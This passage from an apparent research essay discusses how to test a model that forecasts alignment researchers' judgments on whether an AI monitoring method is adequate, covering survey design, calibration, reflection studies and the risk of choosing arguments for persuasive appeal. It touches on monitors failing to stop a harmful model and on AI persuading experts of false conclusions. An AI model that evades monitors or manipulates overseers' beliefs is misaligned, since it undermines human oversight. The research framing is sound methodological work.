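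Once a researcher has read a result, she can't serve in a control group for that result or for a later one that builds on it. With 90 willing researchers, a first experiment would show the result to 45 and use the other 45 as controls. A second experiment, testing a different summary of the same result, could use only those 45 controls, which makes 22 or 23 per group. A third would have 11 per group.

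Colleagues also tell each other about surveys. If a quarter of the control group hears about R from someone in the treatment group and reacts as if they had read it, the measured effect is 9 points instead of 12. A correct forecast then looks 3 points too large, however many researchers take part. Surveys also get passed on, and *Expert Survey* gives forwarding to people outside the original list as one possible reason for its uneven pattern of responses. Personal links can keep uninvited people from answering, but they can't stop participants from telling colleagues about R.

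The experimenter can reduce the problem by assigning whole teams to read R or not. But teammates tend to think alike, so ten answers from one team contain less information than ten from strangers. If teams have $m$ members and a share $\rho$ of the variation in answers lies between teams, the experiment needs $1 + (m - 1)\rho$ times as many people. With teams of ten and $\rho = 0.1$, it needs 1.9 times as many, or 194 researchers instead of 102. That many are unlikely to volunteer, so a short survey is probably the better choice.

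Refusals can also differ between the groups, especially when one group has ten hours of reading and the other has none. Suppose everyone in the control group finishes but a fifth of the treatment group quits. If the people who quit would have answered 60% after reading R, the rest average 45%, and the effect looks like 15 points instead of 12. If they would have answered 36%, the effect looks like 9. Recruiting more researchers doesn't remove this error. It helps to ask everyone to commit to the long reading before the coin flip and to give the control group something equally long, though this design almost doubles the budget.

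Follow-up surveys lose more people. The number of experts who completed LEAP's surveys fell by 23% between the first and the second, but by only 4% after that. To get 102 answers at a follow-up with a 23% loss, an experimenter would need to start with about 132 researchers.

Finally, a result can't be used once it is public, because many experts will have read it. R has to stay unpublished while the survey runs, and a test with thirty results requires many research groups to delay publication. This delay could do harm if a result reveals a real weakness in a monitor that companies already use. Newer models may also have trained on R and the researchers' reactions to it, so a developer who wants to test a new version of the Predictor a year later needs thirty new results.

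### An experiment inside peer review

Experts already spend many hours judging research for free, and an experiment can use some of that time. The largest example took place at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference that received 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly chose 22,467 of these reviews to receive feedback from an AI system. The system pointed out vague criticisms, questions that the submitted paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could revise their reviews or ignore the feedback.

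The system cost about 50 cents per review, or roughly $11,000 in all. By the formula above, groups of this size could detect an effect of 0.4 points on the adequacy question. (That is slightly optimistic, because reviews of the same paper aren't independent.)

Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the difference, since the 26.6% excludes about 3,500 reviews that were chosen for feedback but got none, mostly because the system found nothing to improve. With those reviews included, at least 22% of the reviews chosen for feedback were updated, which is still more than twice the control group's rate.

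The feedback changed what reviewers wrote much more than what they concluded. Reviewers who revised after feedback added about 80 words on average, and in a blind comparison two AI researchers preferred the new version 89% of the time. But the average change in scores and the acceptance rate did not differ significantly between the groups. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one chosen review and 30.8% for papers with none. This isn't surprising, since the system was designed to make criticism clearer rather than to argue for or against a paper. So a forecast of how many experts will revise their work after reading something is a poor substitute for a forecast of how their judgment will change.

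Thakkar and colleagues also randomly divided the papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were chosen for feedback. If feedback to one reviewer influences the others, the unchosen reviews in the second group should differ from the reviews in the first. This design would be useful in a field where people talk to each other. An experimenter could assign alignment teams the same way to estimate how much R leaks, though the estimate would be very rough with so few teams.

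A conference could host an experiment with R too. If 1% of ICLR's 11,603 submissions were about monitoring, those papers would receive about 464 reviews, or 232 per group. A random half of the reviewers could read R, and all of them could answer the adequacy question. They would do this after submitting their final scores, so R couldn't affect any author's chances of acceptance. The conference would have to agree, and the reviewers assigned to those papers may not be the group that the Predictor's forecast was about.

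### Adding a model's predictions

A study can also use fewer experts by combining their answers with a language model's predictions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* calls this statistical calibration and cites Broska and colleagues (2025) as an example. The human answers determine the result, and the predictions only help correct for a sample that is unrepresentative by chance.

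Suppose the 50 researchers who read R average 48%. A model has predicted how everyone on the list of 600 would answer after reading R. Its predictions average 46% for the 50 participants and 50% for the whole list, which suggests that the draw included too many sceptics. The corrected average is

$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{Y}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n),$$

where $\bar{Y}_n$ is the participants' average answer, $\bar{f}_n$ the average prediction for those same people, $\bar{f}_N$ the average prediction for the whole list, and $\lambda$ a weight that depends on how well the model predicts individuals. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate rises from 48% to $48 + 0.5 \times (50 - 46) = 50\%$. If the model were 10 points too low for everyone, both of its averages would shift by 10 and the correction would be the same. The experimenter does the same for the control group and subtracts.

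With the best possible $\lambda$, the variance falls by the factor $1 - r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between predicted and actual answers within a group. The sample therefore counts as $1/(1 - r^2)$ times as many people. For example, 50 experts count as about 67 if $r = 0.5$ and about 52 if $r = 0.2$. Giving the predictions too much weight adds noise, as happened in most of the 68 survey questions described earlier, where they had full weight.

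This version assumes that the participants are a random draw from the list, and refusals can easily make that false. *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs predictions only for the participants and uses them to correct for chance differences between the treatment and control groups. It combines predictions from several models with an ordinary statistical adjustment, using weights chosen to reduce the variance. In large samples the estimate is never less precise than the ordinary one, even if the models are badly biased. In tests on several past experiments, cut down to 75 people each, the method gave the same precision with up to 20% fewer participants. With a 20% reduction, 50 experts would give about the same precision as 62 would without the method.

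van Loon and Kanopka derive estimators that stay unbiased in small samples as well, which suits a field of this size. They also provide software that helps researchers divide a budget between human answers and predictions. Predictions are so cheap compared with $227 an hour that the limit for alignment researchers will usually be their accuracy.

All these gains are small compared with those from priors, which can make 50 experts as informative as 139. The two methods also overlap, because a model that predicts individual answers well may do so mainly by identifying which experts are sceptical, and the priors already show that. If the predictions correlate at only 0.2 with the variation that the priors leave unexplained, adding them reduces the required number of experts from 51 per group to 49. The predictions are most useful when the experimenter has decided not to ask for priors, for instance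 to avoid revealing the survey's purpose.

### Using the Predictor in its own test

The Predictor is already producing forecasts about the same people, so the experimenter could take these predictions from it too. Whether this is fair depends on how the experimenter uses them.

Treating simulated researchers as extra participants would invalidate the test. Suppose the Predictor forecasts an effect of −12, and the 50 real researchers in each group show an effect of −7. If the experimenter adds 50 simulated researchers to each group and they show the forecast effect, the combined estimate is −9.5. The Predictor's measured error falls from 5 points to 2.5 because the Predictor supplied half of the answers.

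Calibration doesn't have this flaw, because the estimate is right on average however bad the predictions are. So a developer could use the Predictor if the sealed file contains its predictions for every individual and the rule for choosing $\lambda$. Without such a rule, the experimenter could pick $\lambda$ afterwards to suit the forecast. In the example above, moving $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 raises the treatment group's average from 48% to 52%. If the control group's average stayed at 60%, this would change the effect from −12 to −8 percentage points. The experimenter should also publish the estimate from the human answers alone, and subtract the calibrated estimate's own, smaller variance when scoring the forecast.

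A simpler solution is to use a different model for the calibration, which would remove any doubt about whether the Predictor had influenced the test of its own predictions. The other model's predictions may be slightly worse, but if $r$ were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the 50 experts would still count as 60, down from 67.

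## From a survey answer to a considered judgment

Most of the experiments so far record an answer within minutes of reading. A company that wants to know whether its monitoring method is adequate would rather have researchers' considered judgment, the view they would settle on after enough time, discussion and exposure to objections. A Predictor could forecast the survey answer perfectly and still be far off about the considered judgment.

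### Why the first answer may not last

Few researchers already have an estimate of the probability that a particular monitoring method is adequate. When a survey asks for one, they form an estimate on the spot from whatever comes to mind. If they have just read two pages about a monitor's failures, they will mostly think of failures. Their answer is sincere, but it might have been quite different if they had read something else.

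Readers also haven't heard the objections yet, and people who have read both sides tend to change their minds less. A researcher might read R in ten minutes and only hear from a colleague the next day that the testers ran the monitor with less computing power than companies normally give it.

Effects also fade. In the recession experiment that Haaland and colleagues describe, the learning rate fell by about 60% in two weeks. If R's effect shrank by the same proportion, it would fall from 12 points to about 5. Those 5 points aren't necessarily the considered part, because someone whose answer has gone back to 60% may have found a flaw in R or may have forgotten it.

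Finally, an answer can depend on what the person read or judged just before. Evidence from philosophers suggests that experts often don't notice this and correct for it.

### What "considered" could mean

To forecast a considered judgment, a Predictor needs it defined by something an experimenter can measure. Three candidates are how long a person spent on the question, which objections they addressed, and whether they give the same answer when asked again. A person can score well on any of these measures without having reasoned well.

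| Measure | How to record it | Who could pass anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Hours of reading and discussion | Someone who spends forty hours looking for support for her first opinion |
| Objections met | Whether she can summarise the best objections to their supporters' satisfaction | Someone who can recite objections but never took them seriously |
| Stability | Whether she gives about the same answer a month later | Someone who never changes her mind about anything |

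James Fishkin, a political scientist who organises public deliberations, emphasises the importance of hearing objections. In remarks quoted by The Gazette, he says that people who deliberate acquire information, but also hear the arguments for and against a proposal and judge their merits.

A forecast could combine the measures by predicting, for example, "the mean answer that alignment researchers would give after eight hours with R and the four strongest objections to it, asked again a month later", which an experiment can test. But many philosophers would deny that any such rule defines considered judgment. John Rawls called the ideal reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's general principles and her judgments about particular cases fit together, and he doubted that anyone ever reaches it. On this view, spending hours on a question, considering objections and giving the same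 answer later are only evidence that someone has thought it through.

There might not be a single considered judgment to find. Suppose one researcher reads R and then a defence of the monitoring method, while another reads them in the opposite order. After a year of thought, they settle at 45% and 65%, and neither has obviously made a mistake. An experimenter can test for this by randomizing the reading order and checking whether the two groups' averages converge as people spend more time thinking. If they don't, "the considered judgment of alignment researchers" has no single value to forecast.

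### Philosophers and a minute of reflection

Philosophers are a good test case for reflection because a large part of their job is thinking carefully about hypothetical cases. *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects.

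Each participant judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In one version, a person flips a switch that diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the other, someone either pushes a hiker into its path or drops a person there through a trapdoor. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants rated flipping the switch 3.2 on average when they judged it first and 4.2 when they judged it second. The order affected philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's.

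Philosophers were also sensitive to wording. Participants chose between saving some people for certain and gambling on saving everyone. When the options described how many people would be saved, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble. When the same options described how many would die, 79% did. For the other participants, the figures were 43% and 83%.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked a random half of the participants to reflect before answering, by thinking of arguments on both sides and other ways to describe the case. These participants had to wait 15 seconds before they could respond. They took about twice as long as the rest, with a median of 98 seconds compared with 49 on the first trolley case.

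The reflection did change people's answers. The share who rated the two trolley cases as equally bad was 39% with reflection and 54% without. Yet the effects of order and wording were not detectably smaller. Nor were they smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or among those who said they had already held a stable opinion. (Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later studies confirmed the finding about philosophers.)

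For R, this means giving researchers more time could change the mean without bringing it closer to a settled view. But 98 seconds is still very short, and the trolley problem involves nothing people can look up. An alignment researcher with a free afternoon can reread R's methods, check the numbers and ask someone who has run a similar test.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Some AI experts have spent much longer on a single question. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Eleven participants were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and the other eleven were domain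 experts concerned about the risk. For eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median probability at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median probability at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

Even the fall from 25% to 20% was only partly due to the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their probability, and three of those six credited the increased attention policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since GPT-4's release. The study also had no control group.

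Both groups understood the other side's arguments and could summarise them well, during the project and in later surveys, so they did well on the second measure in the table above. Perhaps most of them had formed a considered judgment before they arrived, so further hours could change little, or perhaps they were stubborn. Also, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited people because they disagreed strongly, and such people may hold their views more firmly than the average expert.

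The groups disagreed much less about a broader question, which was how likely AI is to cause severe harm over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. So a Predictor that had learned only which group each expert belonged to would do well on the question about 2100 but could be badly wrong on this one.

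*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scientists who had run joint studies with their opponents whether the work had changed their own or their opponents' beliefs. Their answers were also mixed. About 34% said it had, 24% said it had not, and 41% said it was complicated. These answers rely on memory, though, and people aren't always good at reporting how their own views changed.

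A Predictor that forecasts "almost no change" for arguments the experts have known for years would probably be right, both after ten minutes and after eight weeks. R is a harder case because it contains evidence that the researchers haven't seen.

### New evidence and other people's opinions

A person who has already stated an opinion might stick too closely to it when new evidence arrives, a form of anchoring. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues tested this in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review* with 108 computer scientists, most of them PhD students. Each reviewed the same invented paper in a 30-minute video call.

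An animated graph presented the paper's main result. The control group saw the full animation, which showed that the method improved an outcome from 2.2 to 2.6 on a five-point scale. The other group saw the graph frozen on its first frame, which showed almost no improvement. After this group submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, showed them the full animation and invited them to revise their scores.

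| | Overall score (1–10) | Score for evidence (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| First review, frozen graph | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| Revised review, working graph | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| Control group, working graph only | 6.0 | 2.4 |

The revised scores were close to those of people who had seen the right graph from the start, and the difference was well within what chance would produce. With 54 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest amount of anchoring. Liu and colleagues also made the correction as easy to accept as possible, because it was unambiguous, the paper's authors weren't to blame for the fault, and the reviewers had held their first opinion for less than half an hour. At a real conference in 2018, only 13% of review scores changed after the authors replied. That could be because reviewers anchor or because most replies are unconvincing.

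Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues ran a randomized trial at a machine-learning conference to test whether the first argument in a discussion sways the other reviewers (*Effect of Positive vs Negative Reviewer-Led Discussion on Herding and Acceptance Rates*). They found no evidence that it does, according to Liu and colleagues. But in another experiment that Liu and colleagues cite, 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from fictitious reviewers.

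It can be reasonable to move towards a colleague's opinion, because she may have noticed something others missed. But because people do this, agreement after a discussion is weak evidence that the discussion improved anyone's judgment.

Deliberative polls build discussion into the survey. In September 2019, 523 Americans travelled to Dallas for a weekend called "America in One Room". *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) describes how they received balanced briefing papers on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They discussed these issues in small groups with moderators, questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another, and answered surveys before and after. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues) compared them with a control group that answered the same questions but did not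 take part in the weekend.

Participants were more likely to moderate their political attitudes in the short run, according to PolicyEd (2022), an educational site. One of its discussion questions is worded as if they later returned to their old views. Their behaviour may have changed for longer. Stanford CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement* describes large effects on turnout and voting nearly a year later.

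If opinions did drift back, it isn't obvious whether people's considered opinions were the ones they held at the end of the weekend or the ones they held a year later. By the end of the weekend, they had spent days on the issues and heard the best arguments on each side. The later opinions had lasted longer, but by then people had probably forgotten many of the arguments. The three measures of considered judgment then give different results, so forecasters have to specify which one they are using.

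The control group helps rule out national news as the explanation for the changes. It can't show whether the briefing papers, the experts or the discussions caused them, because everyone in Dallas got all three.

### Mayors who acted on research

People's actions long after reading something may be better evidence of a settled view than their words. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with Brazilian mayors, who have a lot of control over local policy. At a large convention, the researchers randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on studies that had found that reminder letters to taxpayers raise tax compliance. The session gave 12% as the main estimate of the increase.

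About 38% of the invited mayors came. Fifteen to 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors the researchers had invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they were sending reminders. In the control group, 32% were. Hjort and colleagues estimate that attending the session raised this by 10.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 21. (The estimate compares all invited mayors with all the others, so that the mayors' own choice to attend can't bias it. The invitation alone raised the share by about 4 points.)

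The session also changed beliefs. When asked how much reminders would raise compliance, people in the control group missed the 12% figure by an average of 7 points. Attending the session reduced this error by 1.4 points. Officials in the tax departments, who hadn't been at the convention, also gave more accurate answers when their mayor had attended.

So a 45-minute session about research can affect beliefs and decisions more than a year later. We don't know whether the effect had faded, because nobody asked the mayors for their beliefs at the end of the session. Hjort and colleagues also can't rule out that a recommendation without any evidence would have worked equally well. Moreover, a reminder letter is cheap and uncontroversial, while replacing a monitor that a company has spent two years building is expensive and controversial. R could therefore lead researchers to doubt the method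 without changing what the company does.

### Experiments that vary the time

An experimenter can measure the gap between quick and considered answers directly, by randomly assigning researchers to different amounts of work.

| Group | What its members do before answering |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing |
| Quick | Read R for ten minutes |
| Slow | Study R alone for four hours |
| Objections | Study R and the strongest objections alone for four hours |
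| Discussion | The same, but with two of the four hours in a small group |

The difference between the quick and slow groups is the effect of extra time. Giving objections to one separate group and discussion to another shows the effect of each, which the weekend in Dallas could not show. Critics with no stake in the Predictor should choose the objections before the experiment starts, and the Predictor should submit a sealed forecast for every group. If its forecasts are accurate only for the quick group, it has learned to predict first impressions.

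The field is again too small for the full design, which needs 255 people at 51 researchers per group. Perhaps 90 would take part, enough for three groups of 30, such as the control, quick and objections groups. If priors correlate at 0.8 with later answers, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6.5 points between any two groups. It would probably detect a drop in the quick effect from 12 points to 5, but not a drop from 12 to 9.

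Discussion makes the problem worse because people in the same conversation end up thinking alike. Suppose 30 researchers talk in five groups of six, and afterwards half the variation in their answers lies between the groups. By the formula for teams, each group provides as much information as $6/(1 + 5 \times 0.5) = 1.7$ independent people, so the 30 researchers count as about nine.

Another option is to add objections in stages, as Liu and colleagues did with the corrected graph. A random half of the participants reads R, answers, reads the best objection and answers again. The other half reads both before answering. If the staged half goes from 48% to 53% while the other half answers 55%, the staged half's first impression of R may still be lowering their answers by 2 points. Detecting an effect that small would take hundreds of researchers in each half, but this design would reveal a large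 one.

Asking everyone again after a month tests whether their answers are stable. At that point, the experimenter can also show R again to a random half of those who read it before. Suppose the people who don't see it again have gone back to 55%. If those who reread it return to 48%, the others had mostly forgotten R. If the rereaders also say 55%, they have probably found reasons to discount R, and their new answer is more likely to be a considered judgment.

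It is also worth checking whether individual answers are stable, and not just their average.

### From hours to years

Considered judgments take a long time to collect, so researchers have tried to predict them from quick ones. Evans and colleagues (2018) proposed collecting many answers that take seconds or minutes, plus a smaller number that take much longer, and training a model on both. They tried this with rough numerical estimates and with judgments about whether political statements were true. They acknowledge that their data had serious limitations, and the paper is more useful as a plan than as evidence that the method works.

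The idea would suit alignment research. Suppose everyone who reads R gives a quick answer and 15 randomly chosen readers also give a slow one. If the slow answers have a standard deviation of 15 points, their average has a standard error of about 4 points. But if the change from each person's quick answer to their slow one has a standard deviation of only 8 points, the experimenter can estimate the average change with a standard error of about 2 points and add it to the whole group's average quick answer.

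Extending the trend beyond the longest time anyone has tested gives an imprecise estimate. Suppose different groups of 25 researchers average 48% after 10 minutes with R, 51% after 100 minutes and 53% after 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. Each tenfold increase in time seems to add 2.5 points. A straight line fitted to the three averages gives 58% for a year of full-time work, about 120,000 minutes. But each average has a standard error of 3 points, so the 95% interval for that figure runs from about 45% to 72%.

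That interval also assumes the line stays straight. The same three averages fit a curve that levels off at 57%, and the data don't rule out a jump to 65% in the third month if somebody discovers a mistake in R.

The AI risk debate is a rough check on such extrapolation. The gap between the two groups' medians fell from 24.9 to 19.9 points in eight weeks. At that rate it would have closed after another 32 weeks, early in 2024. But the participants did not expect to agree so soon. They had searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring their views together, and they expected one of the best they found to close only about 5% of the gap.

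A trend over a few hours shows how views change as people think about fixed material, while a trend over several years also reflects new models, other groups' results and respected colleagues changing their minds. The participants in the debate thought that a change of view among their peers would be highly informative, and three of them had already shifted their views because of outside events after only eight weeks. A forecast of what researchers will believe in 2031 is therefore mostly a forecast of news, not of what they would conclude from five years of thinking about today's evidence.

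### When experts agree and are wrong

Even after long thought, experts can settle on the same wrong answer, as nineteenth-century physicists did about the aether.

Companies that sell things online often run A/B tests, which randomly show visitors one of two versions of a page and measure which version leads to more purchases or sign-ups. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), 15 people with at least two years' experience running such tests looked at screenshots from 50 tests and predicted which version had won. They agreed with one another fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their kappa with the real results was −0.03. They were right 48.5% of the time, and were no more accurate when they felt confident.

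Taking a majority vote didn't help, as the majority picked 24 of the 50 winners. Voting cancels out errors only if people make different ones, and these practitioners shared ideas about what makes a good page. Dooskin calculates that their 15 votes held about as much information as 1.8 independent votes. A Predictor that forecast the majority's choice perfectly would also have picked 24 winners.

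The paper comes from a company that sells AI predictions of A/B tests, and it labels the finding as exploratory. Screenshots may also contain very little information about which page will win, whereas R reports a direct test of the monitor. But the practitioners had years of feedback from real tests, while alignment researchers have hardly any feedback on whether a monitor would stop a model trying to cause serious harm.

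The difference between belief and truth matters more when AI is persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The experts in that study were the persuaders, so it doesn't show how easily AI could persuade alignment researchers. But an AI that is more persuasive than a champion debater may be able to convince people of false conclusions as well as true ones.

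The apparent source of an argument may matter too. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who thought they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's view than people who thought they were debating a human. This is only a correlation, and perhaps people who lost the debate were more willing to believe their opponent was an AI. An experimenter who shows researchers an AI-written argument could tell a random subset of them that an AI wrote it.

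Once someone uses the Predictor to pick arguments, its forecasts affect which arguments the experts see. Suppose a company has twenty arguments that its monitoring method is adequate. How much each one would raise researchers' confidence depends on its merit and on its surface appeal, such as confident writing or a vivid example. Across the arguments, the effects of merit have a standard deviation of 3 points, those of appeal have a standard deviation of 4, and the two are uncorrelated. The total effects then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ points.

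A perfect Predictor would pick the argument with the largest effect, which on average is about 9.3 points above the mean of the twenty. Only 9/25 of that advantage, or 3.4 points, comes from merit, and the other 6 points come from appeal. So even if every forecast were exactly right, the company would choose an argument mainly for its appeal.

This can happen even with a Predictor like LawZero's, which gets no reward for influencing anyone, because the person who picks the argument with the highest forecast does the optimising. If the Predictor is imperfect, the highest forecast also tends to be too high, so a good record on randomly drawn arguments may not carry over to arguments chosen this way.

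A Predictor that picks arguments therefore needs a separate check, on questions with definite answers that the experts don't know yet, such as the results of unpublished experiments. The experimenter could collect arguments for both possible results, show some researchers the arguments that the Predictor rates most persuasive, and show others arguments drawn at random. Suppose researchers are right 55% of the time before reading anything and 62% of the time after reading the random arguments. If the Predictor's picks change their answers twice as much as the random arguments do, but leave them right only 54% of the time, its forecasts may be excellent, but nobody should use it to choose what experts read.
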